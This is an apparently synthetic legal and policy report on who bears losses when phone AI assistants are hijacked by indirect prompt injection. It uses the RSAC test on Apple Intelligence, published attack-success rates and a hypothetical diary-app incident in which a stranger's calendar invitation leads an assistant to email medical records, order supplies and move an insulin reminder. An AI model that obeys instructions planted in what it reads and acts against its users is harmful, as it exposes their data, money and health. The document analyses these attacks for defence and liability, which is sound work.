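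RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports 100 trials, each randomly combining an ordinary task, an offensive phrase and a passage from Wikipedia. In each passage, the researchers hid an instruction telling the model to produce the phrase. The model abandoned its task and got the phrase past Apple's filters in 76% of trials. With only 100 trials, the true rate for that mix of materials could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 83%.

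The trials measured whether an attacker could make the model produce certain text. An attack could count as successful without any app sending a message or changing a record. According to daily.dev's *Security reserchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing*, a summary of press coverage, the researchers confirmed that the same method could create or alter contacts, but the 76% success rate doesn't measure how often that would work. The test came before Siri AI, so it is evidence about an earlier Apple model inside other companies' apps.

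*Rotten Apples*, RSAC's technical account, says the damage depends on which data and functions the app's developer gave the model, and on any further defences the developer added. Apple can therefore argue that the developer decided how much a hijacked model could reach. A developer can reply that it had no way to repair Apple's filters. RSAC's estimate that 100,000 to 1 million people used vulnerable apps is rough because it relies on app review counts and an assumption about how many customers write reviews.

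RSAC reported the attack to Apple on October 15, 2025. Apple released protections 160 days later, on March 24, 2026, in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* reported that Apple is also said to have changed its Private Cloud Compute servers. AppleInsider noted that Apple did not publish details of the changes. RSAC had seen no evidence that real attackers used the technique.

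These dates would matter in a claim about the older model. Between October and March, Apple knew about the weakness and most users didn't. RSAC's researchers thought users could do little except avoid apps that combined the model with sensitive data. After March, a user who hadn't installed the update would have a weaker case. It is hard to judge whether 160 days was too long without Apple's knowledge of how difficult the repair was.

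### Why published failure rates can't be compared

AI companies now publish injection test results in their system cards, the safety documents they release with a model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. SecurityWeek reported the Gemini figure from Google DeepMind's research, and VentureBeat reported the Claude figures from Anthropic's cards. OpenAI publishes the share of attacks its models resist, so the table converts the Astra figure to the share that succeeded. The Sol figure is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

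| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Email task, with an attacker that keeps refining its text | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
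| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (updated August 2026) | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 0.21% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cover. The table has no figures for Siri AI or for Gemini working in Android apps.

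The tests set the models different tasks and used different attackers, so the table doesn't show that Astra is about 250 times safer than Gemini 2.5. The task alone can change the result greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it was operating a screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The skill of the attacker matters about as much. OpenAI reports that in one comparison its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. A company can report a low attack success rate because its attackers were weak or because the model had already trained against similar attacks. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 for giving a single score for known attacks on connected services. OpenAI later dropped that test because recent models had nearly perfect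 scores.

Repeated attempts suggest that some situations were much easier to attack than others, which an average success rate does not show. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, more than 99% of targets would have been compromised within 25 attempts. In fact, about a fifth had not been compromised after 200.

We also can't reliably predict one or two victims in the diary app by multiplying Astra's 0.21% by 700 users. OpenAI averaged over many different attacks, while the stranger sent one text to 700 people making nearly the same request. If the text works on one assistant, it may work on most of them, but a badly written text may work on none. TechRepublic also cautioned that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

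Rates from the same test can still show progress. The success rate of indirect attacks on OpenAI's models fell from 3.77% to 0.21% between two models, which is evidence that better resistance was possible by September 2026. Resistance also varies within a generation. GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks according to Cross, so it failed roughly 14 times as often as Astra. An investigator therefore needs to know exactly which model chose the action.

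The figures also help show whether a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. A civil claimant usually has to show that it more likely than not would have. In the browser test of Opus 4.8, the safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. By the 200th attempt in the screen test of Opus 4.6, they had reduced the number of successful attacks by only about 27%. Leaving out the safeguards probably caused the harm if the diary incident resembled the browser test, but if it resembled the screen test, the attack would probably have succeeded anyway.

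### Rules that block and safeguards that lower the odds

A claimant can avoid this argument about percentages by pointing to a rule that would have blocked the action every time. According to a summary by daily.dev, Google protects Workspace, its office software, with both fixed rules and defences that only reduce the risk. The fixed rules clean up web addresses and restrict which tools the model can use one after another. The other defences are classifiers (programs trained to spot malicious text), protective instructions in the model's prompt, and training the model to ignore injected instructions. Only the fixed rules can guarantee a result, which is why Google DeepMind (2025) recommended several layers of protection, with continuous testing.

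The developer could have left out the function that let the assistant change insulin reminders, which would have guaranteed that an injected instruction couldn't use it. People would have had to change reminders by hand, which is slightly less convenient. The app could also have emailed reports only to addresses the user had saved personally, with the assistant unable to add new ones. A patient with a new clinic would have had to type its address once.

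Ordering supplies is less straightforward because no simple rule can distinguish an order the patient wants from an identical one they don't. A $100 per-user spending limit on the assistant would have reduced the maximum loss from $448,000 to $70,000, but patients would have had to place larger orders themselves, making the assistant less useful to someone who finds the app hard to operate.

A fixed rule blocks only what its author thought of. If the assistant could add a delivery note to an order, it might put diary entries in the note, and the rule about email addresses would not stop it. Someone has to check every way information can leave the app. With screen automation, Google would have to enforce most of these rules.

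An operating system can guarantee that a confirmation prompt appears before every purchase, but not that the user reads it. A company that says its product "requires confirmation" has promised only that the prompt will appear, and unwanted orders can still happen.

### Whether an unsolved problem is an excuse

The companies can argue that nobody knows how to build a model that ignores every planted instruction, so one successful attack doesn't show that anyone was careless. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that injection isn't a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google can also show that it worked on the problem, since the success rate of one refined attack on an email task fell from 99.8% with Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% with Gemini 2.5. If courts treated every injection as proof of fault, a company that had made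 its product much harder to attack would be no better off than one that had done nothing.

This argument has some merit, particularly when an attacker uses a new technique against a company with serious defences. EchoLeak, the calendar study and the RSAC test were all demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often criminals succeed. People also benefit from an assistant that can read their email, and most would not want to wait until the problem is solved.

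But the same facts also count against the companies. Willison described the danger to personal assistants in November 2023, and wrote in March 2025 that the problem was as open as before. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* tells ordinary users that someone can share content with instructions planted in it. A company that knows its model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions has to decide what the model may do when that happens. Because the model is hard to fix, the company has more reason to make that decision carefully.

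I the end the answer seems to differ by action.

The case for carelessness is strongest for the dose reminder, where the possible harm was severe and a firm limit would have had almost no downside. It is nearly as strong for sending health records to an address the user had never saved. The orders are a closer call, because every effective limit would also have stopped some orders that patients wanted. The unsolved weakness explains why the model failed with the reminder and the emails, but not why it had those powers despite that weakness.

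Apple's engineers described indirect prompt injection to developers in June 2026, with examples and code, which weakens a small developer's defense that it had never heard of the problem. The perfect rule is easy to name after an accident, so a fairer test is whether someone reviewing the app beforehand would have found the danger by asking, for each function, what would happen if a stranger chose the values. The diary app had four functions, so the review would have taken an afternoon. An OS vendor can't do this for every function in apps it didn't write, so it has to set its limits by type of action. It could still decide that no assistant may change a medication reminder after reading text from a stranger.

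## Reading the developer agreements, store rules and user terms

Before the stranger sent the invitation, the companies and users in the incident had accepted contracts that assign some of the losses. The diary app's developer had a contract with Apple or Google, and the patients had contracts with the developer and with the company that runs the assistant. Each contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, so an investigator has to read the contracts separately for each pair of parties.

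### Apple's terms for exposed functions

Every developer who distributes through the App Store accepts Apple's Developer Program License Agreement. AppleMagazine (2026) reported that Apple published a revision on June 8, the day its developer conference opened. Apple revised the agreement again in the autumn.

The agreement has a short clause on App Intents, the framework for exposing functions to Siri. Apple lets a developer adopt a schema only if the app is designed to carry out that kind of request and its marketing and interface make this clear. The developer may also "donate" actions, by telling the system what a user has done in the app, but must not donate false or harmful ones. The developer may send information obtained through App Intents off the device only as far as necessary to serve the user's request or "in connection with Your Application", and may not use it for advertising.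 The last condition covers voice apps that open from the iPhone's side button.

The clause doesn't establish who is responsible for an action that Siri's model chose, and it doesn't require the developer to ask for confirmation. The diary app probably complied with the whole clause. The limit on moving information off the device is the part most relevant to the incident, because Siri passed the stranger's address to the app, which then emailed the report. But the limit has wide exceptions, and the patients had asked for a report to be emailed.

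In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a developer wrote that their company's legal team had asked for any terms that govern developers' use of Siri and App Intents. The company's app would let Siri submit requests for time off. The developer had found only one section of the agreement that mentioned Siri and App Intents, and asked whether Apple had separate terms for them, as it does for Apple Maps.

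The agreement's general duties matter more to the diary developer. The developer must take "appropriate steps" to protect users' data from unauthorised disclosure and must notify users, in line with the law, if a breach compromises data collected from the app. Apple's example is an email about an unintentional disclosure. The developer therefore bears the $35,000 cost of notices by contract, even though Siri's model filled in the address. A patient or Apple could also argue that appropriate steps would have included refusing addresses the user had never saved. The agreement restricts health information separately, which matters for the duties on medical data.

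Apple changed the security duties in Section 3.2 in the autumn. In the earlier version, the developer promised not to create software that violates the security or integrity of any user or system. That promise fits an attacker better than a developer who left a function unguarded. The developer also promised not to prompt Apple's software in ways the developer knows, or reasonably should know, will produce harmful content. This could cover an app's skill files, since the developer writes them for Siri's model to follow. It would be hard to defend a skill file with instructions for Siri to reorder supplies without asking the patient.

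Apple announced the autumn revision on its news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, where it described the change to section 3.2 only as "updated security and related requirements". An investigator of a later incident needs the text of the revised section and the date the developer accepted it. Apple can change the agreement at any time, and a developer who refuses the new terms can no longer use Apple's software.

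The developer of a diary app with its own AI agent has a more explicit duty. If it uses the Foundation Models framework, it must maintain "reasonable guardrails" that support Apple's rules on acceptable use. It is also responsible to Apple for any outside service it has contracted with, so it couldn't excuse a breach by blaming the company that supplied its model. Siri is different because the developer didn't hire Apple to choose actions. The agreement makes Apple the developer's legal agent for delivering the app and rules out any other agency relationship between them.

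### Whether the indemnity covers Siri's choice

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. The June revision clarified the indemnity that developers give Apple, according to thenote.app's summary of Apple's developer news. The developer must cover Apple's losses from any claim, by users or anyone else, "regarding Your Covered Products", which include the developer's apps. The text expressly includes claims about social engineering, impersonation, financial scams "or any other fraud". The developer must also cover Apple's losses from the developer's use of Apple's software and from any breach of the agreement.

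Apple could argue that the patients' claims concern the diary app, since that app emailed the records, placed the orders and moved the reminder. The indemnity covers losses "related to" such claims, so Apple wouldn't have to prove that the app caused them. The stranger's invitation also resembles social engineering, although it deceived a model instead of a person. The indemnity does not exclude losses caused by Apple's own products.

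The developer would answer that a claim about Siri following a stranger's instructions is about Siri, not the diary app. The invitation came through the calendar and redirected Apple's model before the diary app did anything. The list of frauds also appears in a passage about the developer's apps and content, which suggests that it covers scams people meet inside an app, such as a fake seller in a marketplace.

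The developer's position seems stronger under California law, which ordinarily governs the agreement. In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), the California Supreme Court explained that a company needs clear wording to be indemnified for its own active negligence. Apple's indemnity doesn't mention Apple's negligence. The agreement excludes any rule that would interpret unclear wording against the drafter, but this probably wouldn't help Apple because the *Rossmoor* requirement is a separate rule.

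The indemnity most likely covers claims about how the developer built the app, but not claims that Apple was careless in building or limiting Siri. The division is less clear in practice, because any sensible patient would make both claims in the same lawsuit.

The developer could be liable for the emailed records because its function accepted any address, and for the orders because its app had no confirmation step or spending limit. But Apple's model placed an order nobody had requested. A court could easily divide that $448,000, and it is hard to predict how.

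Apple can also defend itself over the dose reminder by pointing to the developer agreement. In it, the developer acknowledges that Apple's software is not intended for products in which an error could lead to personal injury, and promises to cover Apple's losses from such use. An app that moves insulin reminders closely fits that description. The $28,000 hospital bill may therefore be the loss Apple could most easily pass on to the developer, although it is the smallest in the incident.

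If Apple had to compensate the patients in full and won every argument about the indemnity, it could recover $476,000 from the developer, plus legal costs. The developer might have to start paying much earlier, because Apple can require it to take on Apple's defence before any court has decided who was at fault. The developer also needs Apple's written consent for any settlement that affects Apple's rights, so it could refund the orders without asking but could not give up a claim that belongs to Apple. The law on recourse determines how far an indemnity changes the final split.

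Apple may ask about a developer's insurance, require cover for certain types of apps and have itself named as an additional insured. But some liability policies exclude obligations that the customer took on by contract, such as an indemnity, so the insurer might not pay. The diary developer should check its policy before it exposes a function that spends money.

### What Apple owes the developer

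The developer gets very little protection in return. Apple excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its total liability to the developer at $50, except where the law requires more for personal injury. Even if Apple's carelessness caused the whole disclosure, the developer could recover only $50 of its $35,000 in notice costs under the agreement. The cap doesn't limit a patient's claim against Apple.

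Apple also provides its software "as is", and the developer acknowledges that the software is unsuitable wherever errors could lead to injury or financial damage. Read literally, this would make it unsuitable for most apps that sell anything.

However, Apple itself gave placing an order as an example of a custom action when it announced the November preview. The diary developer could cite this to show that Apple regarded spending a user's money as a normal job for Siri. That would help against an argument that the developer misused the software by exposing the supply order. It probably wouldn't remove the $50 cap, which doesn't depend on whether the use was normal.

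### The missing terms for Siri AI

iClarified's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026) reported that developers could begin internal testing with the preview at once, ahead of App Store submissions in spring 2027. Apple told developers it would "follow up with more details about the terms and usage policies" for experiences that use Siri AI. At that point, developers could build a custom order without knowing the specific terms under which they would release it.

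For now, the general agreement applies. Under it, developers work with unreleased software at their own risk and are told not to use it in a commercial setting or with important data. If the diary developer had let 700 real patients order supplies through the preview, Apple could easily have argued that the developer breached the agreement. After the public release, Apple can no longer make that argument, and the new terms will matter a great deal.

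The most important term to look for is one that treats an action chosen by Siri as the developer's own, because it would remove the developer's best defense against an indemnity claim. Apple might also require a confirmation before purchases, which would tell developers what to build but make a missing prompt a breach of contract. Developers should also want a right to the records of Siri's calls to their apps, because without them they would have to defend a choice they can't see.

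New requirements will not apply retroactively to apps already in the store, though Apple may remove apps that don't meet them. The requirements in force at the time of the incident could therefore differ from those a lawyer finds online a year later.

### Google's agreement and the model provider's terms

Google's Developer Distribution Agreement, the equivalent contract for apps on Google Play, has had a narrower indemnity than Apple's in recent years. The developer covers claims that arise when it breaks the agreement, or when its app infringes intellectual property, defames someone or violates their rights of publicity or privacy. Under that wording, Google could try to pass privacy claims about the emailed records on to the developer. The indemnity would not cover claims over the unwanted orders or the hospital bill unless the developer had also broken one of Google's rules.

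Google would have more difficulty arguing that the diary app violated anyone's privacy in the screen-automation variant, because the app displayed its ordinary screens while Gemini typed in the stranger's address. Google may have other terms for developers it admits to the private preview of exposed functions, and the diary developer should keep a copy of any terms it accepted to join.

A developer has its own contract with a model provider only if its app runs an agent on that provider's model. Business terms for AI models commonly make the customer responsible for how it uses the output. The provider often indemnifies the customer against copyright claims, but that doesn't help when the output is an instruction to email someone's medical records. Providers also tend to cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the diary developer had paid $3,000 for the model over the past year, such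 a cap would limit the provider's liability to less than 1% of the $511,000 loss.

Google supplies model technology for Siri AI under a contract with Apple. App developers have no such contract with Google. Apple and Google have not published theirs, so outsiders can't tell whether either company has promised to cover any of the other's losses.

### What app review can and can't catch

Apple reviews each app and update before it reaches the App Store. The developer has to test the app adequately first, answer Apple's questions and not hide any features. Apple recently tightened the rule against hiding features. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reported on October 16 that the changes include measures against deceptive practices in app review. A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers apps that behave well during review and then change after approval.

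Apple reported that in the previous year it had stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse, so review clearly has some effect. But the diary app's developer is honest, and the app's four functions work as described. The invitation didn't exist when Apple examined the app. The harm required an assistant, an app and a hostile text on the same patient's phone, and the developer had submitted only the app.

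A reviewer could still have spotted the danger. The functions and any skill files come with the app, so the reviewer could ask what would happen if a stranger chose the values. Apple could also install the app, plant instructions in a test calendar and see what Siri does. The agreement lets Apple use submitted apps for security testing, but Apple hasn't promised developers that it will. A short test would probably miss a reminder change that happens once in 700 attempts, but it might well catch a report going to an unknown address.

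A developer can't use Apple's approval of an app as a defence against Apple. The developer remains "solely responsible" for making the app safe and free of defects in design and operation, whatever Apple reviewed or approved. This settles responsibility between the two companies, but it doesn't determine what Apple owes a patient. Users have also raised that question in lawsuits against app stores.

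The rule on hidden features affects the remote off switch that could have stopped the later orders. Turning off a function that Apple has reviewed is very different from adding one it hasn't, but the developer should still describe the switch when it submits the app, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake it for a dormant feature.

Google Play's rules restrict other companies' agents more than Google's own. Android has an accessibility interface, meant mainly to help people with disabilities, that lets an app read and operate other apps' screens. Google doesn't let ordinary apps use it to plan and carry out actions autonomously. This gives the diary developer some protection from an unknown company's agent but none from Gemini, whose screen automation runs through a separate system that Google built into Android.

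Apple has made a similar distinction on the Mac. It announced stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a permission that can expose a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history, and explained that the risks would grow as AI agents became more autonomous. A claimant could ask why the same concern didn't lead to firmer limits on Apple's and Google's own assistants. The companies could reasonably reply that they can build safeguards into their own assistants but can't inspect everyone else's, though the strength of that reply depends on how well the safeguards work.

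### Whether Siri counts as third-party AI

On November 13, 2025, Apple revised its review guidelines to require notice and consent before an app shares personal data with third-party AI services, Somatirtha reported in *Apple Tightens App Rules*. The rule is in guideline 5.1.2(i). Apple may remove an app that shares users' data without consent, according to *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*, Sifaoui's 2025 memo for the Open Terms Archive.

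If the diary app sent entries to a model from OpenAI, the developer would clearly need the patient's consent. It is less obvious whether the rule covers a function that returns diary entries to Siri. In Apple's agreement, a "third-party" SDK (a package of ready-made code that developers add to their apps) means one that Apple did not provide. If the guideline uses the word in the same way, it does not cover Apple's own models. Those probably include the large model that runs in Google's data centres, because Apple still provides it to the user.

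The developer should still tell patients that an assistant can read the diary. The agreement requires "clear and complete information" about how the developer discloses user data, whoever receives it. Apple's terms for SiriKit, an older framework for connecting apps to Siri, also require a developer to tell users if the app enables Apple to process recordings of their speech. The App Intents clause doesn't include a similar requirement, but a patient would reasonably expect to be told about the assistant's access.

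Better disclosure would not have prevented the incident. A patient who agrees to let Siri read the diary has not agreed to let a stranger have a copy, and no privacy policy could have named this recipient. The guideline covers data that a developer decides to share, but the stranger got the records through a decision by Apple's model.

### What the patients agreed to

Apple's usage terms for Apple Intelligence, which include Siri AI, cover usage limits, unreasonable use, availability, device requirements, age restrictions and enforcement. None of the terms covers Siri taking the wrong action in another company's app. A patient who read them after the incident would learn that Apple may withdraw a feature without notice, but would not learn who pays for the supplies.

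Apple may also restrict automated or fraudulent use, which it identifies partly from patterns of use. Hundreds of assistants sending reports to the same address could look automated or fraudulent. A patient who receives a notice of restricted access has reason to save it, because it may show when Apple noticed something unusual.

The usage terms supplement the device's software licence, which is more likely to contain any limit on Apple's liability to the patient. Past versions of the iPhone licence capped that liability at $250, except where the law required more for personal injury. Google's general terms of service apply to Gemini. Recent US versions capped Google's liability at the greater of $200 or the user's fees for the past 12 months, but did not limit liability for gross negligence.

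If those figures still apply and the caps are enforceable, neither cap would cover a $640 order for someone who uses the assistant for free. Together, the 700 patients could recover at most $175,000 from Apple or $140,000 from Google for $448,000 in unwanted orders. An investigator should check the licence for the software version on the patient's phone before relying on either figure.

The patient also has a licence agreement with the diary developer, and Apple dictates some of its terms. In Apple's minimum terms, the user acknowledges that the developer, not Apple, is responsible for addressing claims about the app, including those about defective products, consumer protection and privacy. The developer must also give its name, address and contact details for complaints. These terms make it even more likely that the developer will receive the first complaint about Siri's choice.

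The acknowledgement shouldn't stop a patient from suing Apple over Siri. It covers claims about the app and its use, and a patient can argue that Siri is a separate product made by Apple. Apple would reply that the patient was using the app through Siri. That argument seems strained when the patient never asked for the order or the reminder change.

The minimum terms also let Apple enforce the developer's licence against the patient, although Apple isn't a party to it. But the patient can't sue for breach of the developer's promise to Apple to protect user data, because Apple's agreement with the developer excludes any benefit to third parties. The promise may still be useful as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

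### Where the contracts stop

If the patient with the changed reminder had lost consciousness while driving and hit a cyclist, none of the caps would apply to the cyclist's claim, because the cyclist never accepted a licence from Apple, Google or the developer. But an insurer that paid the patient's hospital bill usually takes over the patient's own claim, along with any valid limits on it.

The indemnity would not affect the cyclist's rights either. If a court ordered Apple to pay, Apple would have to pay and then try to recover the money from the developer. A business with a modest income from a diary app may not have $476,000. An indemnity from a bankrupt company is worth very little, so the OS vendor can't rely on its contract to remove the risk.

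A contract also can't override mandatory consumer law. Apple's agreement limits the indemnity and several disclaimers to what the law permits, and it forbids developers to restrict their liability to users beyond what the law permits. Many countries don't let a business exclude liability to a consumer for an injury caused by its own negligence. Courts are therefore most likely to reject the caps for the hospital bill and more likely to uphold them for the unwanted orders, which are purely financial losses. A data-protection regulator investigating the 700 disclosures would apply its own test of who was responsible for the records, whatever the companies had agreed.

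## Deciding what the user authorised and who bears an unwanted payment

A patient who finds a $640 charge for diabetes supplies will probably call the bank before thinking about Apple, Google or the diary app. The bank will ask whether the patient authorised the payment, which is not quite the same as whether they wanted it. The supplier will ask the same thing if the patient refuses to pay for the goods.

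### Why it matters that software is a tool

Agency law covers people who act for others. If a patient (the principal) sends a neighbour (the agent) to the pharmacy with a shopping list, the patient owes the pharmacy for whatever the neighbour buys from the list. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit has applied these rules to AI, using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law.

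An agent has actual authority when the principal has allowed the act, in words or by letting the agent do similar things before. Apparent authority depends on how things look to the outsider. If a neighbour buys something from a pharmacy for a patient, the pharmacy can hold the patient to the purchase when something the patient said or did made it reasonable to believe that the neighbour could buy it. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised purchase by knowingly accepting its benefits afterwards.

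A legal agent has to be a person, and the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This can make things worse for the user, because a tool, unlike a neighbour acting for a patient, has no authority to exceed. An order sent by the patient's own software therefore looks like the patient's order.

But the company behind the software is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplied AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. A patient could similarly argue that Apple or Google acts as the patient's agent when its assistant makes a purchase. Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled when a consumer's AI agent can bind the consumer. Courts will probably ask what the user authorised even if they call the assistant a tool, because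 otherwise a stranger could bind the patient by typing instructions for the assistant into a calendar invitation.

### "Reorder what I am short of"

The patients in the incident asked for a report, not supplies, so the assistant had no actual authority to order anything unless a patient had routinely let it restock.

Suppose instead that a patient said "reorder what I am short of", and the diary showed that one $60 box of test strips was missing. The stranger's text raises the order to $640. Actual authority covers what an agent would reasonably understand the principal to want. A neighbour who found a stranger's note in the patient's letterbox, asking for another $580 of supplies, wouldn't think the patient wanted them. The patient therefore authorised the $60 box but not the rest.

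The vague request still weakens the patient's position. If the stranger's text had only steered the assistant to an $80 brand of the same strips, the patient could hardly call the purchase unauthorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, predicts that disputes will centre on details nobody specified. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. If an attacker manipulates only such unspecified details, the result is hard to distinguish from a model's bad choice.

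The supplier would rely on apparent authority. The patient saved a card in the app and let an assistant use it, and the order arrived in the usual form. This argument is good for a $60 order but weaker for one ten times the patient's normal size.

A patient who knows what happened and uses the strips has probably ratified the purchase. Someone who opens the box without knowing hasn't ratified it, but should stop using the strips and contact the supplier once they find out.

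### Contracts made by machines

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, has rules for contracts that software makes. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* argues that the Act applies to AI shopping agents, including when they make mistakes.

Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing, and a person's acts include those of their "electronic agent". The supplier can therefore argue that the patient's assistant placed an order, the supplier's system accepted it, and the patient owes $640. According to the drafters' comments, the patient can still prove fraud or another reason why the order shouldn't count.

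The Act also lets an individual cancel some mistaken transactions, and a contract can't take this right away. The right applies when the individual makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent and the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must then report the error promptly, return the goods as reasonably instructed, and not have used or benefited from them.

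Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) presents this rule as a way for customers to reverse an AI agent's errors. It adds that a customer who could have corrected an error but did not do so has arguably adopted the transaction. But the rule's wording fits the diary incident poorly. The rule is meant for someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website, and the patients typed nothing wrong. The drafters' comments leave errors made by the machine itself to the ordinary law of mistake.

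That law gives buyers less protection, because a buyer who alone was mistaken can usually cancel only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A supplier that received one $640 order had no reason to suspect a mistake, but a supplier that received 700 of them within days, all through one small diary app, arguably did.

### What a confirmation proves

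Suppose a prompt appeared before the order, while the assistant was emailing the report. It might read "Pay $640 to this supplier for test strips?" and name the company, or it might just read "Continue?"

A patient who approves the first prompt has agreed to the purchase, even without reading it, because agreement in contract law generally depends on what a person's conduct reasonably conveys. A patient who approves the second has agreed to continue the task they requested, sending an email. The two prompts also leave different evidence. Goodwin warns companies that a voice prompt or checkbox isn't enough, and that their records need to establish what the consumer reviewed and authorised.

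Naming the recipient helps less with the emailed records. Anyone can judge whether $640 is too much, but few patients know their clinic's email address by heart, and a stranger can choose one that looks right. A useful prompt would show that the address came from a calendar invitation sent by someone outside the patient's contacts. A patient who saw that and still approved the email would have a hard time blaming anyone else.

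People often approve prompts without reading or understanding them. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions screen while installing an app, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

The design of a warning can make a large difference to whether people heed it, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured responses to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's, and past a quarter or fewer of the warnings about malicious sites. The two browsers had different users and remembered exceptions differently, so design doesn't explain the whole gap between them. Both studies are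 old, and neither involved an assistant spending money. They make it hard for a company to claim that it expected everyone to read a routine prompt, but they don't show that warnings are useless.

An approval should shift responsibility to the user when the prompt disclosed the fact that made the action harmful, in terms the user could check. It doesn't shift responsibility if the prompt was vague, or if the prompt was accurate but the assistant had just repeated the stranger's lie that the clinic recommended the order. Even when responsibility doesn't shift, the patient may still be bound by the contract with the supplier. A buyer deceived by an outsider can often cancel, but usually not if the seller shipped the goods in good faith. The patient would have a better complaint against the company whose assistant passed on the lie.

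The wording also affects the user's share of fault for an injury. Most US states reduce damages by the claimant's percentage of fault, and many bar the claim once that share reaches about half. If a jury found the hospitalised patient 20% at fault, the $28,000 claim would fall to $22,400. Using a feature that the phone's maker advertised is hardly careless, but approving "Move insulin reminder from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m.?" might be, especially for someone who has managed the same doses for years.

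### The $640 order under payment law

Payment law can give the patient a refund without proof that any company was careless. The table first covers the case where the order was unauthorised, then the case where the bank proves it was authorised.

| Payment | Most the user bears if unauthorised | Main deadlines | If authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Usually $50; up to $500 if more orders follow a late report | Two business days after learning of a lost or stolen card; 60 days after the bank sends the statement | $640 |
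| US credit card | $50, often nothing under card-network rules | 60 days after the first statement, for a billing dispute | $640, unless a dispute over the goods succeeds |
| EU payment | €50, often nothing; the full amount after fraud or gross negligence | Without undue delay, and within 13 months | The full amount, with a limited refund right for eight weeks |

The caps for debit cards come from Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* has the current text. A patient who reports late owes at most $50 for transfers up to the end of the two business days, plus any later transfers that a prompt report would have stopped, up to a total of $500. With a single $640 order, the total therefore stays at $50. If the invitation remained in the calendar and caused a second $640 order the following week, the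 patient could owe $500.

The patient might owe nothing, because the two-day deadline runs from the loss or theft of an "access device", such as a card or code, and the patient still has both the card and the phone. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a consumer has no liability for an unauthorised transfer made without an access device and reported within 60 days of the statement. A bank could argue that the stored card number was itself an access device.

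Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if a customer writes the PIN on the card. If all 700 orders were unauthorised debit payments, the patients would bear at most $35,000 of the $448,000, assuming one order per patient and reports within 60 days.

A credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges is capped at $50, and the major networks have voluntarily reduced it to zero, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, regardless of who authorised the order. The patient should therefore refuse the parcel, or offer to return it, and write to the card issuer within 60 days. Goodwin notes that the merchant bears the loss in practice.

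Under the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive of 2015, the payer's bank generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer was grossly negligent or fraudulent, as Zammit and Savona also summarise it. The bank normally has to refund the money by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear €50 if someone misused a lost or stolen card, but not if the payer couldn't have noticed the problem beforehand. Gross negligence means serious carelessness, such as keeping a PIN in plain view beside the card. Leaving an assistant on its default settings falls well short of that.

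European law also comes close to requiring the better of the two prompts. For most online payments, the bank must check two independent proofs of identity and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. Some payments are exempt, including certain charges that a merchant starts with a stored card. If the bank didn't require this check, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

A European patient who said "reorder what I am short of" can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if they authorised the payment through the seller without knowing the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected.

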